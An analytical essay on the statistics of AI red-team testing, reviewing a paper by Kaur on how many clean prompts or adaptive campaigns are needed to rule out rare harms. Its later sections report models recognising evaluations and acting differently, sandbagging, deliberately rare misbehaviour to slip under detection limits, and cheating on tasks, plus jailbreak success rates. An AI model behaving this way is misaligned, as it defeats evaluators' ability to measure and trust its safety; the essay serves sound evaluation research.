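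Popular models receive a very large number of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. OpenAI has since put its number of active users at 1.2 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026).

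If a model answers a billion queries a day, its developer might tolerate any number of rude answers below ten million a day. The unacceptable rate for rudeness is then one in a hundred, and 299 clean prompts would keep the chance of false certification below 5%. For usable instructions for making a nerve agent, the developer might consider even one answer a day unacceptable. That rate is one in a billion, and meeting the same standard would take about three billion clean prompts.

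Even one in a billion is a loose limit if a single failure could be catastrophic. When every query fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N queries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Jones and colleagues use a version of this formula that gives each query its own probability. At a harm rate of one in a billion, the model would have a 63% chance of at least one failure each day. To keep this chance to 5%, the developer would need a harm rate of about one in 19.5 billion. To rule out a higher rate, with the usual 5% cap on false certification, the developer would need about 58 billion test prompts without a failure, or 58 times a day's traffic.

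The factor of 58 is ln 0.05 divided by ln 0.95, so it doesn't depend on the size of the deployment. A developer who relies on clean results alone for this much assurance must always run about 58 times as many test prompts as there are queries in the period the test is meant to cover.

Developers can reduce the number of test prompts they need by considering only the requests that could lead to the harm. If a model receives a billion queries a day and one in a million is about nerve agents, it receives a thousand such queries a day. One harmful answer a day is then a rate of one in a thousand among them, and staying under the cap on false certification takes 2,995 prompts instead of three billion. But the developer has to know how many of these requests arrive and have good reason to think that the test prompts resemble them. Attackers can undermine both assumptions by sending more requests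 or disguising them.

Some industries have official limits on how often dangerous failures may occur. For US aircraft, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Such a threshold may define what a dangerous model could do without setting a rate at which doing it would be unacceptable.

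*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, scored one developer 0% on whether it expressed its risk tolerance as a quantified severity multiplied by a quantified probability. The developer defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but gave no probability for any specific risk. Without a probability, an outsider cannot work out p_u or how many prompts the developer should have run.

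### When people disagree about odds and costs

Substituting the formula for τ into the one for the number of trials gives

n ≈ ln(L × O₀) / (p_u(1 − r))

Prior odds and costs appear only inside the logarithm, so even large disagreements about them have a limited effect. Here are three invented people who consider the same model, with r at 0.5:

| | Prior probability of "risky" | L | Prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100 | Prompts if it is 1 in 10,000 |
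|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident developer | 10% | 10 | 21 | about 2,100 |
| Regulator | 50% | 100 | 915 | about 92,100 |
| Sceptic | 90% | 1,000 | 1,808 | about 182,100 |

The sceptic's L × O₀ is ninety times the regulator's, but the sceptic asks for only about twice as many prompts. A tenfold disagreement about the unacceptable rate would matter more, because it would change the number of prompts tenfold. The developer asks for so few prompts because they were nearly ready to release the model before the test.

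With a budget of 100,000 trials and an unacceptable rate of one in 10,000, a benchmark can satisfy the regulator but not the sceptic, so the same harm is above the boundary for one and below it for the other. Kaur writes that the boundary is "not a matter of judgment or of methodological taste". That is true of the calculation, but p_u, r, L and O₀ all involve judgment. She partly deals with this in her reporting template by asking laboratories to publish L and O₀ alongside the threshold τ calculated from them. Readers who disagree about either value can then calculate their own threshold and compare it with the same likelihood ratio. If they disagree about p_u or r, they need a new likelihood ratio, which they can calculate from the number of independent trials.

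A harm can also be so severe that it is hard to quantify. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), points out that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. An infinite L would make τ zero, so no number of clean prompts could reach it.

For a fixed harm rate, any finite cost ratio L requires fewer prompts than its size suggests. From even odds, an L of one billion takes 4,114 clean prompts at an unacceptable rate, p_u, of one in a hundred, only four and a half times the regulator's 915. But it would make little sense to keep p_u at one in a hundred for a harm that bad, because greater severity lowers the rate anyone could accept as well as raising L. Making a harm a thousand times worse might add about 1,400 prompts through L and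 multiply the total by a thousand through p_u. Arguments about a catastrophic harm should therefore focus more on the acceptable rate than on the cost ratio.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends looking to British safety regulation for a way to avoid infinite costs. Whoever is responsible for a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This standard gives a developer a reason to stop adding safeguards, but it doesn't set a harm rate for a test to rule out.

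Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to settings where safety is critical and uncertainty is high, partly because it works poorly for harms that are hard to quantify. They describe several alternatives, including robust decision-making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. Planners test each option against many plausible futures instead of one best estimate. A regulator could do the same here by checking whether a clean result would justify release across a range of values for L, O₀ and p_u.

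Who sets these values also matters. A developer bears most of the loss from a delay, while much of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so a developer who counts only its own losses will set a lower L than the public would. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, decides how often a catastrophic accident is acceptable.

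## Can a clean result outweigh an observed failure?

Most people would treat one observed failure as stronger evidence than any number of passes. The classic statement of this view comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that programmers can use testing to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". One of his examples was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. Trying every pair would take more than 10,000 years, so a tester can check only a tiny fraction of them. But a single wrong product proves the circuit is faulty.

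*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* appears to reach the opposite conclusion for common harms. With 520 prompts and an unacceptable harm rate of one in a hundred, Kaur finds that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer. Her abstract describes the clean result as "outweighing a single reproduced failure". Her arithmetic is right, but at that harm rate both results are evidence that the model is acceptable.

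### The crossing rate

In Kaur's usual case, where r is 0.5, a harmful answer doubles the odds of "risky", which is one bit of evidence. Each harmless answer provides much less evidence, c, for "acceptable". If the unacceptable rate is one in a thousand, c is about 0.00072 bits.

Each harmless answer gives c bits of evidence for "acceptable", so a clean result on n prompts gives nc bits. A failure gives 1 bit for "risky", but if the other n − 1 answers are harmless, they reduce the total to 1 − (n − 1)c bits. With 520 prompts and an unacceptable rate of one in a thousand, a clean result gives 0.375 bits for "acceptable" and a result with one failure gives 0.625 bits for "risky", so the result with one failure is stronger evidence.

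At higher harm rates, each harmless answer is worth more. This strengthens the clean result and offsets more of the failure. The two results are equally strong when

nc = 1 − (n − 1)c

For other values of r, a harmful answer carries log₂(1/r) bits, which replaces the 1. Since n − 1 is almost the same as n, the condition becomes 2nc ≈ log₂(1/r). For small harm rates, c is approximately p_u(1 − r)/ln 2. Substituting this and solving for p_u gives what Kaur calls the crossing rate:

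crossing rate ≈ ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

When r is 0.5, the crossing rate is 0.00133, or one in 750, with 520 prompts and about seven in a million with 100,000 prompts.

Kaur compares the two results at five harm rates, all with 520 prompts and r at 0.5. Her table gives only the amounts of evidence, and the last row below adds the direction:

| Unacceptable harm rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
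|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits from a clean result | 3.78 | 1.88 | 0.375 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Bits from exactly one failure | 2.77 | 0.88 | 0.625 | 0.963 | 0.996 |
| What one failure is evidence for | acceptable | acceptable | risky | risky | risky |

The clean result is weaker evidence towards the right of the table because it becomes less surprising. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains the general rule. Someone's confidence in a claim before a test must equal the average of the confidence levels they might have afterwards, weighted by how likely each one is. An expected result can therefore change their confidence only a little, and an unexpected one must change it more.

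Suppose the unacceptable failure rate is one in 10,000 and someone starts with a 50% probability of "risky". They have about a 96% chance of seeing a clean result, which would lower that probability to 49%, and a 4% chance of seeing at least one failure, which would raise it to 66%.

### Both results can favour the same side

If the unacceptable rate is one in a hundred, a risky model should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and an acceptable one between two and three times. One failure is fewer than expected from either, but the acceptable model has a 19% chance of failing exactly once, while the risky model has a 3% chance. Someone who started at even odds would see a 13% chance that the model was risky after one failure, and a 7% chance after none.

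Kaur's main comparison shows that a perfect score is more reassuring than a nearly perfect one, which few people would dispute, but it doesn't show that a clean result can outweigh evidence of danger.

In a 520-prompt test with one failure, the evidence reverses direction at a rate of 0.00267, or one in 375, which is twice the crossing rate. At that rate, the 519 harmless answers exactly cancel the harmful one. Kaur says this in the body of the paper and notes in a caption that her graph doesn't show the reversal. But she leaves it out of the abstract, the introduction and the conclusion. In the introduction, she even cites the 1.4 figure as a sign that her method is not "tuned to disparage benchmarks".

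Her explanation of the change is also slightly loose. She says that a single failure favours the safer hypothesis because it is fewer than the risky hypothesis predicts, but the comparison has to include what both hypotheses predict. If the unacceptable rate is one in 400, a risky model would fail 1.3 times on average and an acceptable model 0.65 times. One failure is then fewer than the risky hypothesis predicts, but it is still very weak evidence for "risky", at 0.06 bits.

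When the unacceptable failure rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a clean result can outweigh evidence of danger. Fewer than four failures in 520 prompts still favour "acceptable", and four favour "risky" by 0.25 bits. A clean result provides 3.78 bits of evidence for "acceptable", which outweighs the 3.27 bits for "risky" from seven failures but not the 4.28 bits from eight. As a rough check, combining a clean test with one that has seven failures gives seven failures in 1,040 prompts, or 0.67%, which is closer to the acceptable rate than to the unacceptable one.

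By the same arithmetic, at a failure rate of one in a hundred, a developer can offset one failure with about 139 more harmless answers. Dividing the odds of "risky" by a hundred takes 915 prompts with no failures or 1,053 with one.

A vague report of failure can support the opposite conclusion from an exact count. Suppose a laboratory says only that its test found some harmful output. A risky model would fail at least once 99.5% of the time and an acceptable one 92.6% of the time, so the report is only 0.10 bits of evidence for "risky". A report of exactly one failure would instead count in the model's favour. A clean result is stronger evidence than the vague report whenever the unacceptable rate is above about one in 540, and the clean result always favours "acceptable" while the vague report always favours "risky".

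### Where a clean result outweighs one contrary failure

A clean result conflicts with a result of exactly one failure in 520 prompts, and is the stronger of the two, only when the harm rate is between the crossing rate (one in 750) and twice that rate (one in 375). None of the five harm rates in Kaur's table is in this range.

A clean result can outweigh an observed failure when the unacceptable failure rate is one in 500. The clean result provides 0.75 bits of evidence for "acceptable", while one failure provides 0.25 bits for "risky". Starting from even odds, the clean result would lower the probability of "risky" to 37%, and the failure would raise it to 54%. A developer who ran two such tests, one clean and one with a single failure, would end at 41%.

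The top of the band is always twice the bottom, and adding prompts to the test only moves the band to rarer harms. When r is 0.5, a clean result inside the band provides between half a bit and one bit of evidence. The weakest standard in Kaur's claims table, halving the odds, requires one full bit. Once a clean result meets even that standard, a result with one failure on the same test would no longer be evidence for "risky". In Kaur's usual case, a clean result therefore outweighs one contrary failure only when both are weak evidence.

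The claim is more impressive when acceptable models are much safer than risky ones. Suppose the unacceptable rate is one in a hundred and r is 0.001, so that an acceptable model fails once in 100,000 prompts. For 520 prompts, the band now runs from about one in 150 to one in 75, which includes the headline rate of one in a hundred. A clean result gives 7.5 bits of evidence for "acceptable", and one failure gives 2.4 bits for "risky". Starting from even odds, the probability of "risky" would be 0.5% after the clean result and 85% after the single failure. The clean result is the stronger evidence here, but a developer who saw the failure would still have good reason to worry.

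If r is zero, an acceptable model never fails, so one genuine failure shows that the model is unacceptable. Dijkstra had this case in mind, because a correct multiplier never gives a wrong product. Kaur can give a failure less weight because she assumes that an acceptable model also fails sometimes. That assumption is harder to defend for severe harms.

### A failure that testers can reproduce

So far, "one failure" has meant one harmful answer in n trials, which is evidence about how often a model fails. The abstract instead refers to a "reproduced" failure, one that the testers obtained again when they repeated the procedure. That is evidence about whether the model can fail this way at all.

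*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction between capabilities and propensities. A model is capable of a task if it would usually succeed when it tried, and its propensities are what it tends to do. For example, a model might know how to help someone build a biological weapon but refuse. Kaur defines capability slightly differently. She asks whether any procedure could draw the harmful output from the model, so a model that had the knowledge but could never be made to reveal it would count as incapable.

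Kaur gives a reproduced failure a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure would produce such a finding from an incapable model. If ε is 1%, the ratio is 100, or 6.64 bits, assuming the procedure would always succeed against a capable model. If it would succeed against only one capable model in five, the ratio would be 20, which is still strong evidence.

The value of ε depends mainly on the scoring. A grader might mistake a confident but useless recipe for a real one, and repeating the prompt may produce the same recipe and the same mistake. The automatic judges in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark flagged 37.9% of safe answers. At that rate, one flagged answer would have a likelihood ratio of at most 2.6. Two would have a ratio of at most 7, and only if the judges' mistakes were independent. A reproduced failure is much more convincing after an expert has checked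 that the output would work.

A clean result is weak evidence about whether a model can produce the harm. Kaur gives it a likelihood ratio of about 1 "whatever n is", because a capable model might produce the harm so rarely that a clean test would be likely anyway. This goes too far if most capable models would fail often under the testers' procedure. But suppose a third of capable models would never fail under that procedure, though they would under a better one. The likelihood ratio could then never fall below one third, even after a billion clean prompts. A change of procedure can make a large difference, as in Barnett and Thiergart's cybersecurity example, where the result rose from 5% to 71%.

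In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) likewise say that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Some evaluators therefore test "helpful-only" versions of models, which lack the usual training to refuse. These tests can reveal a dangerous ability that the released version would normally refuse to use.

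The two kinds of failure also matter to different people. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, Gray Swan's attacks on an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in coding environments 4.7% of the time when the attacker had one attempt, 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred. The 4.7% figure is most relevant to an attacker who tries once, and the 63.0% figure to one who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed 99% of the time, so some targets must have been much harder than others. An attacker who already has a prompt that works reliably can reuse it, and the model's good behaviour on the other 519 prompts gives no protection.

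Kaur warns against comparing the 0.375 bits from a clean result at one in a thousand with the evidence from a reproduced failure, which would make the failure look eighteen times as strong (an ε of 1% gives about that ratio). She calls the comparison invalid because the two quantities concern different questions. The abstract's wording encourages the same mistake in the other direction by comparing a clean result's evidence about frequency with a reproduced failure's evidence about capability.

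A clean result can outweigh an observed failure if "failure" means one harmful answer in a test of how often the model fails, and "outweigh" means only that the clean result provides more bits of information. For a developer who wants to know whether rude answers are rarer than one in a hundred, a clean run of 520 prompts is better evidence than one rude answer, and either result is reassuring. But if experts have confirmed that a model gave working instructions for a nerve agent, and testers can reproduce them, no number of refusals on other prompts can show that the model is unable to provide them.

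## Does the limit also apply to testers who adapt?

A human attacker can learn from each refusal and change the next prompt, as many automated attackers do. In an afternoon, either may find a failure that thousands of fixed prompts would miss. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur extends her limit to these testers by changing what the two rates in her formula describe.

The earlier notation made p_u and p_s look like properties of a model. Kaur corrects this by pointing out that a harm rate also depends on the test procedure, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker the testers have in mind and the way they sample. She therefore defines two elicitation rates for each procedure. The first, q1, is the probability that the procedure draws harm out of a risky model. The second, q0, is the probability that it draws harm out of an acceptable one. If the testers run the whole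 procedure n times, independently, and find no harm, then

likelihood ratio = ((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))ⁿ

This formula is the same as the earlier one except for its symbols, so the limit still applies. A passive benchmark is the special case where q1 is p_u and q0 is p_s. For a rare harm, a fixed list has two rates close to zero, while a skilled attacker might have a q1 of 0.9.

### How much one clean campaign is worth

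Kaur calls the evidence from one clean trial the procedure's discrimination, κ, measured in bits:

κ = |log₂((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))|

Suppose a red team's campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. A risky model then has a 0.1 chance of surviving the campaign, and an acceptable model has a 0.9 chance. A clean campaign, meaning one the model survives, therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, or 3.17 bits of evidence. A single clean prompt from a passive benchmark provides 0.00072 bits when the unacceptable rate is one in a thousand, so a developer would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match one clean campaign. Two clean campaigns divide the odds that a model is risky by 81, and three divide them by 729.

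A red team that also breaks 85% of acceptable models provides far less evidence. An unacceptable model then has a 0.1 chance of surviving and an acceptable one 0.15, so a clean campaign provides 0.58 bits. If the team breaks 90% of both kinds, a clean campaign provides no evidence, because both are equally likely to survive.

| q1 | q0 | Bits from one clean campaign | Five clean campaigns divide the odds of "risky" by | Chance that an acceptable model survives all five |
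|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 | about 59,000 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.32 | 3,125 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 7.6 | 0.008% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.001% |

The last column shows a second problem with a team that breaks almost everything. A developer with an acceptable model would practically never get the clean result. The developer would also learn little from a break, since it multiplies the odds of "risky" by only 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06.

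Kaur invented her rates to illustrate the formula. In the caption of her table of examples, she mistakenly writes that one campaign at 0.9 and 0.1 and five campaigns at 0.9 and 0.85 differ "by two orders of magnitude" in the evidence they carry. They carry nearly the same amount, 3.17 and 2.92 bits. She may have meant to compare five campaigns with five, but those carry 15.85 and 2.92 bits, a factor of about five. As likelihood ratios they are about 59,000 and 7.6, a factor of nearly 8,000. Her argument survives the mistake, because five poor campaigns still carry slightly less evidence than one good one.

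She is also slightly imprecise when she says that discrimination depends on the gap between the two rates. Rates of 0.99 and 0.19 have the same gap as 0.9 and 0.1, but they give 6.34 bits, exactly twice as many. The formula compares the chances of surviving, so a clean result is most persuasive when a risky model would hardly ever survive.

The general form of Kaur's limit follows directly. A developer who can afford N campaigns and needs a likelihood ratio of τ must have a procedure with

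κ ≥ log₂(1/τ) / N

Five campaigns can divide the odds by a hundred only if each provides at least 1.33 bits. If q1 is 0.9, any q0 below about 0.75 meets that requirement. Kaur concludes that her impossibility theorem counts against "undiscriminating red teaming", not against red-teaming in general.

A campaign will not necessarily have a high q1 when the harm is rare. Suppose the testers send 100 unrelated prompts, the unacceptable rate is one in a thousand and the acceptable rate is half that. Then q1 is 9.5%, q0 is 4.9%, and a clean campaign provides 0.072 bits of evidence, the same as 100 prompts from a passive benchmark. It can provide more only if reading the model's answers actually helps the testers get closer to a failure.

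### One campaign is one trial

An expert may send a hundred messages in a campaign, each written in response to the last answer. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because the rates q1 and q0 are the chances that the *campaign* succeeds. A tester who multiplied the 3.17 bits by the number of messages would wrongly claim 317 bits from that one trial. She considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse her method in their own favour. For a second trial, the testers must start again with a different operator, or a different random seed if the attacker is a program, and carry nothing over from the first attempt.

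Even a fresh start may not make the campaigns independent. A q1 of 0.9 could mean that every risky model gives way in nine campaigns out of ten, which leaves it a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving five. It could also mean that nine risky models in ten always give way and the tenth never does, because it resists everything this team knows how to try. A risky model then has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving five campaigns, the same as for one, so five clean campaigns divide the odds by 9 at most, and the figure of 59,000 is far too high. A second team with different methods would provide more evidence than four repeats by the first.

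Automation makes tests easier to repeat, but the limit still applies. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had AI investigators probe each model in about 4,100 sessions, based on about 2,100 scenarios. An investigator could rewind or restart a conversation, so a single session might contain dozens of conversations, but under Kaur's rule each session is still at most one trial. If some behaviour never appeared and the sessions were independent, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about one in 1,370 sessions. If sessions that shared a scenario always had the same result, the bound would be about one in 700.

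Anthropic's testers do adapt, but the company still accepts that some behaviours are so rare that "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well", and regards this as an inherent limitation of testing behaviour. This view is close to Kaur's second theorem.

### Reference models

To find out how much evidence of safety a clean campaign provides, the testers have to try the same procedure on a model they know is dangerous, which Kaur calls a positive control. If the red team cannot break the dangerous model, its failure to break the new one is no evidence that the new one is safe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their procedures break them.

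A small number of campaigns gives only a rough estimate of q1. A team that breaks the reference model in nine campaigns out of ten would estimate q1 at 0.9, but the 95% lower bound is about 0.61. If q1 is at that lower bound and q0 is 0.1, five clean campaigns divide the odds by about 62.

The choice of reference model matters too. Developers often have a "helpful-only" version of a model, without the usual safeguards, and a red team could probably break it on the first request. This would put q1 close to 1 and make a clean result on the released version look almost conclusive. But the developer mainly worries about a model that refuses nearly everything and has one hidden weakness. A useful reference model would need a weakness of that kind, perhaps one the developer planted. Kaur grants that any reference model's resemblance to the model under test is an assumption.

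The other rate, q0, is harder to measure. Measuring it requires a model known to be acceptable, and a developer with a reliable way to identify one would have little need for the test. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q0, which is cautious because a higher q0 makes a clean result weaker evidence.

The caution may weaken the evidence only a little. With q1 at 0.9, raising q0 from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the evidence from a clean campaign from 3.17 to 2.32 bits. Lowering q1 from 0.9 to 0.5, with q0 at 0.1, would reduce it to 0.85 bits. Uncertainty about q0 seriously weakens the evidence only if q0 might be nearly as high as q1. This can easily happen when automatic judges flag many safe answers, as those in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark did.

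### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Developers usually publish an attack success rate rather than q1 and q0. Kaur says this amounts to reporting q1 alone, but that is true only when the tested model is already known to be risky. For a new model, the attack success rate is how often attacks on that model succeeded, and a reader needs both q1 and q0 to interpret it.

Readers also cannot safely compare one attack success rate with another, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Chouldechova and her co-authors, most of them at Microsoft, argue that a comparison is meaningful only if the two rates describe quantities worth comparing and the researchers measured both accurately. They show that published comparisons often fail the first condition, partly because the name "attack success rate" is misleading. The rate is usually the share of attack *goals* that the attackers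 achieved, and studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal.

One of the paper's cases is a study that compared two attacks on Meta's Llama 2. The older attack, which adds a computer-generated string of text to each request, succeeded for 31% of requests. The study's own attack, which varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words, succeeded for 89%. But the researchers generated only one answer per request with the older attack and 392 with their own, eight under each of 49 settings. They then used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison can't show which attack is better.

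Testers can often succeed just by repeating a request. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and sent each one unaltered to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with the randomness turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in the other study had reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, an elaborate attack that scores 60% with about 50 attempts per request is not impressive if plain repetition scores 83%.

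The number of attempts matters just as much to a clean result. Finding no successful attacks on 100 goals is far stronger evidence after 392 attempts per goal than after one. A laboratory that measured q1 with many attempts per goal cannot use that value to interpret a test that allowed only a few.

A comparison can also fail because of the judge's mistakes. In a constructed example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and a judge scores 80% of each model's answers correctly. But the attack success rate calculated from the judge's scores is 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because its mistakes are mostly missed harms for the first and mostly false alarms for the second. The same could happen with a reference model and the model under test, and reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal it.

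### Models that recognise a test

A value of q1 from a reference model is useful only if a risky model would respond to the red team in the same way, and a model that recognises the test may not. Suppose a risky model gives way in 90% of the campaigns it mistakes for real use, but recognises half of all campaigns as tests and behaves well in those. Its true q1 is 0.45, and with q0 at 0.1, a clean campaign carries 0.71 bits instead of the 3.17 it would carry if q1 were 0.9.

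If the risky model recognised every test, its q1 would be zero. A clean campaign would then be slight evidence that the model was risky, with a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, because acceptable models sometimes fail and this one never would. Kaur's κ does not show which way the evidence points, because its definition takes an absolute value. A developer who looked only at κ would see 0.15 bits and assume they were reassuring.

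Laboratories have published a good deal of evidence that models recognise tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the International AI Safety Report that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. Models do not always mention recognising a test. Anthropic has looked for unspoken recognition in its models' internal activity, the numbers they compute while they work. akulakov reports in *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning* that the company found it in about 29% of test sessions with a model it described in April 2026. When researchers suppressed the activity linked to recognition, the model cooperated with misuse somewhat more often and was slightly more deceptive.

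Anthropic now also reports how often recognising a test appears to influence what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures of 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much recognition changes behaviour, or in which direction. Kaur's formula needs that estimate, because a developer who knows the 43% figure still cannot correct q1 without knowing what the model would have done in the other setting.

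Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that a model's reasoning about being tested reduced its covert misbehaviour. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial, and that it acted *less* ethically when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking game. Anthropic found both patterns in the internal activity of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1. In some transcripts the model silently treated the situation as a test and behaved well. In others it thought it was being tested on whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. A red team would count that compliance as harm, though the model might have refused a request it thought was real.

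*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside researcher's attempt at a more direct measurement. The researcher gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of behaviour. The line lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the figures are right, the line raises Fable 5.2's chance of completing ten runs without cheating from 1.6% to 48%. A tester who didn't know that the line had changed the model's behaviour would see ten clean runs as strong evidence that the model rarely cheats.

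### Deliberate underperformance

Recognizing a test can also distort measurements of what a model is able to do, sometimes by raising its score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model worked out which web research test it was taking and decrypted the answers. The greater worry for safety is "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which models did worse on tests that appeared to be about safety than on those that appeared to be about capability.

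Anthropic looked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in 800 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities, 500 of them from a helpful-only model, and a grader model found no real sign of it. Kaur's method applies to this clean result too. If the transcripts were independent and the grader missed nothing, sandbagging probably occurs in fewer than one transcript in 270. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model that sandbagged skilfully would leave a transcript that looked like a genuine failure.

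A model could instead choose to misbehave so rarely that its harm rate falls below Kaur's boundary and no test of ordinary size would catch it. Anthropic tests for this ability by instructing models to take some harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, 1% of the time. Models took the action at least occasionally when the prompt supplied a random string or a working method for making a random choice. When they had to find their own source of randomness, none of the models tested took the action in 4,000 attempts. These models therefore seem unable to use the strategy without help, but Anthropic notes that a model that acted more rarely than it intended would be even harder to detect.

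Making tests more realistic may not solve the problem. Brazilek and Ornament discuss a covertly misaligned model that misbehaves only when it is sure that a situation is real and not a test. Its q1 would be zero in any test that left it unsure. They propose making real use look more like testing, so that the model would rarely be sure.

### Kaur's bottleneck argument

Kaur argues that adaptive testing is more likely to make the limit stricter than to let testers escape it, even though skilled attackers might find rare failures faster than random sampling does. The argument relies on models recognizing tests. Suppose that a model infers it is being tested and adopts a single strategy for the whole evaluation. The test results then depend on the model's safety only through that strategy. By the data processing inequality, which also prevents testers from gaining evidence by reworking their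 results, no combination of tests can reveal more about the model's safety than the strategy itself would.

For example, suppose that 95% of risky models and all acceptable models would behave perfectly throughout any evaluation. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.95, no matter how many campaigns it comes from. Adding a second red team or a new benchmark would not lower this bound, because the same strategy governs the model's behaviour in all of them.

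The reasoning is valid if its assumption holds, but it doesn't show that the limit is low. If only 1% of risky models adopted the perfect strategy and the rest eventually failed the tests, passing them could divide the odds that a model is risky by nearly a hundred. The limit depends on how differently risky and acceptable models behave under test, and Kaur has no evidence about that.

She also uses the wrong measure for the cap. She says the bottleneck's "capacity" limits the evidence, but capacity measures average information, which cannot exceed one bit when there are only two possibilities, risky and acceptable. Her ceilings are logarithms of likelihood ratios, which have no such maximum and reach 15.85 bits in her example of five campaigns. Van Erven and Harremoës proved a version of the inequality for the largest likelihood ratio, and using it would repair the argument. The cap would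 then be the most extreme likelihood ratio that any strategy could give if the testers could see it directly.

Some evidence avoids the bottleneck. Researchers who read a model's internal activity may learn things that its chosen behaviour hides. Anthropic's researchers, for example, found that a model had recognised it was being tested but never mentioned it. A model may also fail to recognise some tests, or to keep to its strategy when an attacker finds an unexpected weakness.

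The argument doesn't apply to a model that has a rare flaw but no strategy for hiding it. For such a model, the question is whether adaptive testers can beat random sampling, as some methods for finding rare outputs are designed to do. Kaur says her bottleneck argument "is not a proof", and she considers how well adaptive testing finds rare harms to be the most important open question about both her theorems.

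## How do existing public test sets measure up?

Fixed lists of prompts are easier to judge than red teams that adapt, because anyone can count the prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur audits eight widely used test suites by their number of prompts, without running them on any model. She uses no other facts about the individual suites and applies the same harm rates, taken from published estimates, to all of them. Any other list of 520 prompts would therefore get the same marks as AdvBench.

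Her text names five of the suites, and the other three each have between 299 and 2,100 prompts. The last two columns of this table give the chance that a model with the stated failure rate would get a clean result, if the prompts were independent:

| Suite | Prompts | What counts as a failure | Clean result at 1 in 100 | Clean result at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | refusing a harmless request | 8.1% | 78% |
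| StrongREJECT | 313 | a harmful answer | 4.3% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | a harmful answer | 1.8% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | a harmful answer | 0.5% | 59% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | a wrong multiple-choice answer | almost 0% | 12% |

At a harm rate of one in a hundred, every suite except XSTest keeps the chance of false certification below 5%, but none does at one in a thousand. To stay below 5% at one in 100,000, AdvBench would have to be 576 times as long.

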